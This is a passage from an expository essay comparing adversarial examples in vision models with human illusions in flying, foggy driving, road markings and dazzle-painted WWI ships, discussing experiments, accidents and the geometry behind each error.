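Wei and colleagues then tried to choose who would see what, which Wallisch and Karlovich couldn't do with the Crocs. Eighteen people each judged about 500 digits. The researchers adjusted a copy of the network to each person's answers, then used two people's copies to make images that should look like one digit to the first person and another to the second. Compared with the earlier images, the pairs of people split between the two intended digits about 3% more often. When they did split, the share in which each person saw the digit meant for them rose by about 12%. The gains are small, but they suggest that a few hundred answers carry some usable information about where a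 person's boundaries between digits lie.

Reznik and colleagues used similar images to test how well robust models can substitute for human judges. An evolutionary search steered an image generator until one robust model confidently gave one label, such as lion, and another gave a different one, such as race car. This produced 1,008 images from four models, and ten people judged each image. On the images made to target it, each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The models did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

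Part of this result follows from the design. The two models gave opposite answers to every image, and people had to pick one of those answers, so each choice matched exactly one model. The four scores therefore had to average about 50%, but individual scores could be far from it. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the models, that model scored at least 85%. The design therefore doesn't explain why none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others. On images made to divide other pairs of models, where the design doesn't force the average, the same four matched people 65% to 72% of the time.

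These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Robust training controls a model's answers only near the photographs it learned from, and Gaziv and colleagues stayed fairly near a starting photograph, while this search could use any image the generator could produce. Gaziv and colleagues also changed images towards what a model would classify as a dog and checked whether people agreed, whereas this search looked for images that models classify differently, so a model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Reznik and colleagues point out that people may also have weaknesses that nobody has found, because it is so difficult to target one person's vision.

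### Mistakes or accurate reports

The grey squares and the evolved wheels are illusions in the ordinary sense. The squares have identical pixel values and the wheels don't move, so anyone can check that the viewer is wrong. Both would also meet the intent-based definition of an adversarial example if it extended to people, since researchers designed them to cause a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues distinguished illusions from adversarial examples partly because nobody produced illusions by optimisation, but these images were optimised. Their inducers fill most of the picture, however, so they exceed the usual limit on perturbation size.

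Other optimised images can be correctly seen in more than one way. A digit halfway between a 3 and a 7 is as ambiguous as the duck-rabbit. Diffusion models can also make pictures that show a different object when rotated, skewed or shuffled. Geng, Park and Owens called theirs visual anagrams in 2024. Transforming such a picture changes the image that reaches the eye, so both answers are right. The altered vases are a less obvious case. If one version contains faint cat-like features, people who call it the more cat-like of the two may be correct.

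Photographs altered with robust models are the hardest to classify as adversarial or not. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error when it differs from the label of the original photograph. But if the program gives a frog something like a dog's muzzle and fur, and most people say "dog", they may simply be describing the picture in front of them. Borji's formula requires the correct answer to stay the same, and whether it does here depends on the oracle, the source of the correct answer. If the oracle is whatever stood in front of the camera, the picture still shows a frog, but by that standard a photograph of bananas with a crocodile painted over it still shows bananas. If the oracle is a panel of people who can study the picture for as long as they like, the correct answer may now be "dog".

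The evidence that people made mistakes is stronger for Elsayed and colleagues' images, because people with more time generally gave the original answer. In the robust-model experiments, people saw each image for at most 800 milliseconds. A useful test would give people unlimited time with those images and ask both what each one looks like and what the original photograph showed. If they could tell that the original showed a frog, their quick answer of "dog" was a mistake.

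## Illusions in flying, driving and dazzle-painted ships

The people fooled by the optimised photographs were looking at screens, and their mistakes were harmless. Pilots and drivers act within seconds on what they see, and most of the illusions they meet are unintended. During the First World War, however, navies painted thousands of ships in the hope of creating illusions.

### The shape of a runway

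A pilot who lands by eye usually tries to descend at about 3 degrees. One nautical mile (6,076 feet) before the runway, the aircraft should be about 318 feet above it. Pilots cannot see that height directly, so they learn how a runway normally looks from the correct path and compare each approach with that memory.

Suppose a runway has length $L$ and width $W$, and its near end is a distance $D$ ahead of an aircraft at height $h$. Its apparent height in the pilot's view, divided by the apparent width of its near end, is roughly

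$$s \approx \frac{hL}{W(D+L)}.$$

Halving the runway's width changes $s$ as much as doubling the pilot's height above the runway. So to a pilot who trained on a runway 100 feet wide, a 50-foot-wide runway of the same length looks like the familiar one seen from twice as high. A pilot who descended until the shape looked right would be at 159 feet one mile out, on a path of only 1.5 degrees. *7 Visual Illusions To Be Prepared For On Your Next Flight* (2024), from the flight-training site Boldmethod, warns of this error and adds that a pilot who goes too low can get dangerously close to obstacles.

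Slope has a similar effect. If a runway slopes upwards by 1 degree, a pilot on a correct 3-degree path sees its surface at an angle of 4 degrees and has the impression of being too high. To restore the usual angle, the pilot would have to fly a 2-degree path.

Pilots' assumptions about runway width come from experience, and the direction of the error follows from the geometry. Runways are therefore a clearer case of a learned expectation causing an illusion than the Müller-Lyer figure, although training advice doesn't establish how large real pilots' errors are.

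### The black-hole approach

At night, a pilot may see the runway's lights and almost nothing around them. The pilot can then feel too high and descend too early. Gibb, in *Visual Spatial Disorientation*, calls this black-hole illusion a leading type of visual disorientation among pilots. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, considers the conditions particularly hazardous when there are no lights before the runway and city lights or rising ground beyond it. Rising ground before the runway can also make an approach seem too high, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

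One proposed explanation is that pilots in the dark unknowingly keep the runway's apparent height constant, when it should grow as they approach. For a pilot at height $h$ and distance $D$ from a runway of length $L$, that apparent height is about $hL/(D(D+L))$. The table shows the path that would keep it constant for an 8,000-foot runway and a pilot who starts at the correct height eight nautical miles away.

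| Distance to the runway | Height on a 3-degree path | Height if the apparent size stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 miles | 2,547 feet | 2,547 feet |
| 4 miles | 1,274 feet | 727 feet |
| 2 miles | 637 feet | 227 feet |

Two miles out, this pilot is about 400 feet too low, and any hill or tower on the way is invisible.

A TWA airliner, N821TW, crashed near Cincinnati in 1967 on a night approach in falling snow, killing 70 of the 82 people aboard. Investigators found that the crew had flown by eye "without adequate altimeter cross reference", according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. They were less certain that an illusion had occurred, but said the partly lit, irregular ground may have given an illusory sense of safe height.

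### Adding an independent measurement

Airports counter these errors with the precision approach path indicator (PAPI), a row of four lights beside the runway. Each light looks white from above a set angle and red from below it, and the four angles differ slightly. On a 3-degree path, the pilot sees two white lights and two red ones. On a 1.5-degree path, the pilot sees four red lights, whatever the runway's width, slope or surroundings.

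The altimeter gives pilots a separate check on height. A pilot who knows the distance to the runway can expect to be about 318 feet up for each remaining mile, so 727 feet at four miles is far too low. The attitude indicator uses a gyroscope to show how the aircraft is tilted relative to the true horizontal. It still works when a sloping cloud bank or a row of lights on a hillside looks like the horizon. Because an instrument can also be wrong, pilots practise looking from one to the next and comparing them, a habit they call the cross-check.

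None of this has to change what the pilot sees. The narrow runway may still look too far below, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The pilot's knowledge helps by changing which evidence the pilot uses to fly the aircraft.

Instruments also protect pilots from illusions of the inner ear. The balance organs respond to forward acceleration much as they do to a backward tilt, so a pilot who accelerates inside a cloud can feel the nose rising when it isn't. Accident statistics don't always separate these illusions from visual ones. According to SKYbrary, a Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing, and found that disorientation or visual illusion helped cause 21% of them, or about 16. The figure doesn't show how often pilots experience an illusion and land safely.

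### The collision over Carmel

On 4 December 1965, two airliners bound for the New York area were approaching Carmel, New York. An Eastern Air Lines Constellation was at 10,000 feet and a TWA Boeing 707 was at 11,000, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The Constellation's first officer thought the two aircraft were about to collide, and the Constellation pulled up. The 707's crew reacted by rolling right, then left and down, and the two aircraft collided.

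The US Civil Aeronautics Board found that the Constellation's crew had misjudged the vertical gap between their plane and the 707 because of an optical illusion created by "the up-slope effect of cloud tops", as quoted in MiGFlug's *Missing 25 Feet of Wing, He Landed It*. The crew climbed to avoid the 707, which would otherwise have missed them. Flight Safety Australia's *Meeting of metal* describes the Board's reconstruction, in which the 707's left outer wing struck the Constellation's tail. Four people on the Constellation died, while all 58 aboard the 707 survived.

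Another aircraft at the observer's own height appears level with the true horizon, whatever its distance. The 707 was 1,000 feet higher, so from five nautical miles away it would appear 1.9 degrees above the true horizon. Cloud tops ten miles away and 2,000 feet above the Constellation would also appear 1.9 degrees up, and anyone who took them for the horizon would place the 707 at the Constellation's own height. The 707 would appear higher as it came nearer, reaching 4.7 degrees at two miles, but if the gap was closing at 400 knots, only 18 seconds would then remain.

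Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because the captain had 11,508 flying hours and the co-pilot 8,090, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Lockheed L-1049C Super Constellation in Carmel*. The crew's altimeter measured only their own aircraft's height. They also needed the other aircraft's height, which modern collision-avoidance equipment receives by radio.

### Speed in fog

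Fog roughly doubles the risk of a road accident, according to Culham (2012) in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, blamed many such accidents on an error in perceiving speed. In their simulated view from a moving vehicle, people judged misty and foggy scenes to be moving more slowly than clear ones. People told to drive at set speeds along a winding road sped up as the view became foggier, The Independent reported. The error fits the finding that faint patterns look slow, which some researchers attribute to the visual system's prior expectation that things move slowly.

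Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, argued that such experiments had simulated the wrong thing. They had lowered contrast equally everywhere, as a dirty windscreen does, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Pretto and colleagues therefore mixed grey into each part of the scene according to its distance $d$, leaving a share of the original colour equal to

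$$\alpha = e^{-fd},$$

where $f$ is the density of the fog. With their moderate fog ($f = 0.1$ per metre), 61% of the colour remained at 5 metres and 5% at 30 metres. They also made uniform versions with the same overall contrast.

Twelve drivers compared the speeds of pairs of scenes, and ten others tried to drive at a speed they had just practised in clear conditions. The table gives averages over target speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h.

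| View | Speed that looked equal to the clear reference | Speed people drove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform loss | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe uniform loss | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

Uniform loss of contrast made the scene look slower, as Snowden and colleagues had found, but fog made it look faster. Pretto and colleagues also invented "anti-fog", which hides the near road and leaves the distance clear. A scene in anti-fog had to move at 121.6 km/h to look as fast as a clear one moving at about 60 km/h, and people drove much too fast in anti-fog.

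They concluded that perceived speed depends on where in the view contrast is lost. This may be because fog hides the distant road, which moves slowly across the view, and leaves the near road, which moves fast. For a driver travelling at 60 km/h with eyes 0.8 metres above the road, a point on the road 5 metres ahead sweeps downwards at about 30 degrees per second, and a point 50 metres ahead at only 0.3.

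This is good evidence that a uniform grey veil is a poor model of fog, but weaker evidence about ordinary foggy roads. The simulator's moderate fog cut visibility to 30 metres, and its severe fog to 10. TRL's *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980) measured real traffic on Britain's M4 in daylight fog with visibility down to 150 metres. Speeds hardly changed until visibility neared 150 metres. The simulated road was also empty, so drivers faced no risk of a collision.

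Fog can still be dangerous even if it makes cars seem faster than they are. At 70.9 km/h, a driver covers 10 metres in half a second, so the drivers in severe fog could not have stopped within the distance they could see, though they had been asked to hold a speed rather than choose a safe one. Another danger, according to *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, is that people in fog tend to overestimate how far away things are and follow the car ahead too closely.

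### Small vehicles and painted bars

Someone waiting to cross a road has to judge when a vehicle will arrive. If the vehicle is moving steadily towards them, dividing its image size by the rate at which the image grows gives the time until it arrives. For example, a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide might both be 40 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second. The motorcycle's image is 1.15 degrees wide and grows by 0.43 degrees per second, while the car's is 2.58 degrees wide and grows by 0.97 degrees per second, so the division gives 2.7 seconds for both.

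People who rely on image size or growth alone will expect the motorcycle to arrive later than the car, a mistake called the size-arrival effect, and may pull out in front of it. Poor visibility may make this mistake worse, but Sudkamp, Korec and Souto (2023), in *The effect of contrast on perceived speed in a road-crossing scenario*, point out that road research on contrast has mostly studied how drivers perceive their own motion.

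Road engineers sometimes try to slow traffic with an illusion. They paint bars across the lane before a roundabout or junction and make the gaps smaller towards the end. If the gaps shrink from 7 metres to 3, a driver at a steady 25 metres per second crosses 3.6 bars per second at first and 8.3 at the end, and may feel the car accelerating. To keep the rate constant, the driver would have to slow to about 11 metres per second.

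If drivers slow down after engineers paint the bars, the illusion may not be the cause, because bright stripes also warn drivers that something is coming. A better test would compare bars with shrinking gaps to evenly spaced bars on similar roads. If both slowed traffic by the same amount, the bars would be working as a warning.

### Aiming a torpedo

In 1917, Britain began painting ships in bold stripes, zigzags and blocks, a style that became known as dazzle. The artist Norman Wilkinson usually gets the credit, although the zoologist Graham Kerr also has a claim. Wilkinson accepted that paint could not hide a ship at sea, so he tried to make submarine commanders misjudge it before they fired.

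A torpedo travelled at about 35 knots, so the commander had to aim ahead of the ship. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the ship's course and the line from the ship to the submarine. It is 0 degrees for a ship coming straight at the submarine, 90 for one crossing side-on and 180 for one heading directly away. The torpedo and the ship meet if they move sideways across that line equally fast, so the angle $\beta$ by which to aim ahead satisfies

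$$\sin\beta = \frac{v_{\text{ship}}}{v_{\text{torpedo}}}\,\sin\alpha.$$

Suppose a ship crosses side-on at 20 knots, 750 metres away. The right lead is 34.8 degrees. If the commander thinks the course is 80 degrees, the torpedo hits about 8 metres behind the middle of the ship. If he thinks it is 60 degrees, the torpedo passes 66 metres behind the middle, which would miss a ship 100 metres long but hit one of 150 metres. Errors matter more on slanting courses, because the sine of the course angle then changes faster with the angle.

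### Blodgett's model ships

In 1919, Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first quantitative experiment on dazzle. Observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships on a moving belt and turned a dial to show each ship's course. He tested 12 designs, most of which used false perspective. Their patterns got finer towards the bow, as the texture of a real surface does when it recedes, so the bow should look turned away from the viewer. He reported errors as large as 60 degrees for dazzle-painted ships and almost none for plain ones.

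Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, found serious problems with that result. Some of Blodgett's subtractions and averages were wrong, and nobody knows who judged the plain ships or how often. He also ignored the direction of the errors in judging the ships' headings, which matters because two effects were at work. The twist that the paint was meant to cause always makes the bow seem to turn away from the viewer. A pull towards the horizon makes any distant ship look more side-on, whether it is approaching or leaving.

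After removing 40 unusable results out of 288, Meese and Strong found that approaching ships looked turned away by 31.4 degrees too much and departing ships by 18.0 degrees too little. The pull is the average of the two, about 25 degrees, and the twist is half their difference, about 7 degrees. The twist went in the expected direction for all 12 designs, which would happen by chance about once in 4,096 tries. Blodgett's designs therefore worked, but most of the error he measured was the pull, which had nothing to do with the paint.

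To replace his doubtful control, they showed 16 people photographs of six of his ships and the same photographs with the paint edited to grey. The pull towards the horizon was 19.4 degrees for both, and dazzle added only 3.1 degrees of twist. The photographs were a poor substitute for his models, so the 3.1 degrees may be an underestimate, but the equal pull is strong evidence against his claim that plain ships produced no errors.

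The pull toward 90 degrees is a reasonable inference. From far away, a ship on a course of 60 degrees has almost the same outline as one on a course of 120. An observer who can't tell which it is makes the smallest errors on average by answering 90.

### Simulated attacks and real losses

Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024) measured the same two effects, twist and pull, in *Dazzle camouflage*, using a computer model of the liner Mauretania. Sixteen people judged the ship's course when it was plain grey and when it wore each of five patterns. A pattern of regular circles in false perspective made the bow look twisted by about 10 degrees, but the ship's actual wartime design added only about 1 degree to the 3.6 degrees found for grey. The pull was at least three times as large as the twist in every condition, and it was strongest for the grey ship.

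Lovell and colleagues then used these errors to simulate torpedo attacks on ships of different lengths, speeds, courses and distances. Hit rates barely differed between the painted ships and the grey one. Twist adds to the pull when a ship is approaching and partly cancels it when the ship is leaving, so the same paint can protect a ship on one course and make it easier to hit on another. People with more sailing experience showed less pull, so twist could matter more for them. Lovell and colleagues think dazzle might have protected long, fast ships that experienced submariners attacked from far away. This benefit is much narrower than the navies hoped for, and it depends on a guess about how well wartime submariners judged courses.

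Dazzle patterns also seem unlikely to have changed how fast ships appeared to move. In *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) asked groups of 15 people to compare the speeds of patterned and plain rectangles. At 20 degrees per second, high-contrast zigzags and checks looked about 7% slower than the plain shape. The patterns made no significant difference at 3.33 degrees per second or at low contrast. A 100-metre ship at full speed, seen from a kilometre away, moves at about 0.7 degrees per second.

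The effect could matter at short range. Scott-Samuel and colleagues calculate that a patterned Land Rover crossing at 90 km/h, 70 metres from someone firing a rocket-propelled grenade, would travel 12.5 metres before the grenade arrived. A 7% error would put the shot about 90 cm behind the point of aim.

We can't tell from wartime records whether dazzle worked. Allied ships sunk, damaged or captured rose from 1,523 in 1916 to 3,725 in 1917, the year dazzle was introduced, and fell to 1,649 in 1918. But submarine activity tripled between 1916 and 1917, and escorted convoys began in mid-1917. After the war, the British concluded that there was no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans celebrated that only 1% of their painted ships had been sunk, but didn't compare them with unpainted ones. Britain had spent £2.5 million on the paint, more than £225 million in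 2024 money.

### Dazzle compared with an attack on a classifier

Dazzle resembles an adversarial attack more than the classic illusions do. An adversary designed it to make a particular observer make a particular mistake, and the correct answer stayed the same because paint doesn't alter a ship's course. The paint was a large, visible change, like the alteration to the traffic sign in Borji's argument against limits on pixel changes.

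Both navies tested dazzle patterns on painted models in viewing theatres. The painters had no gradient to guide them, much like an attacker who can see a network's answers but not its weights. Each pattern also had to work from every angle, whereas an attacker who alters a photograph needs to fool the network only on that image.

Dazzle paint fits the formal definition of an adversarial example least well on the condition that the observer must be right before the change. People also misjudged the direction of the plain grey ship, by 20 degrees or more on many courses. For a departing ship, the twist moves their answer closer to the true direction.

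Dazzle also affected a ship-recognition program, which it was not designed to fool. Lovell and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which the program, trained on unpainted ships, correctly identified 72% of ships in bright weather. Its accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers put dazzle on two test ships. Paint absent from the training data could cause this drop without exploiting anything specific to the program's weights.

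Submariners had a defence much like the pilot's instruments. Identification books gave the true length of each class of ship. If a ship 150 metres long spans only 130 metres across the line of sight, its course must be at about 60 or 120 degrees to that line, whatever the paint suggests. The commander could then tell whether the ship was approaching or leaving by watching it for a while.
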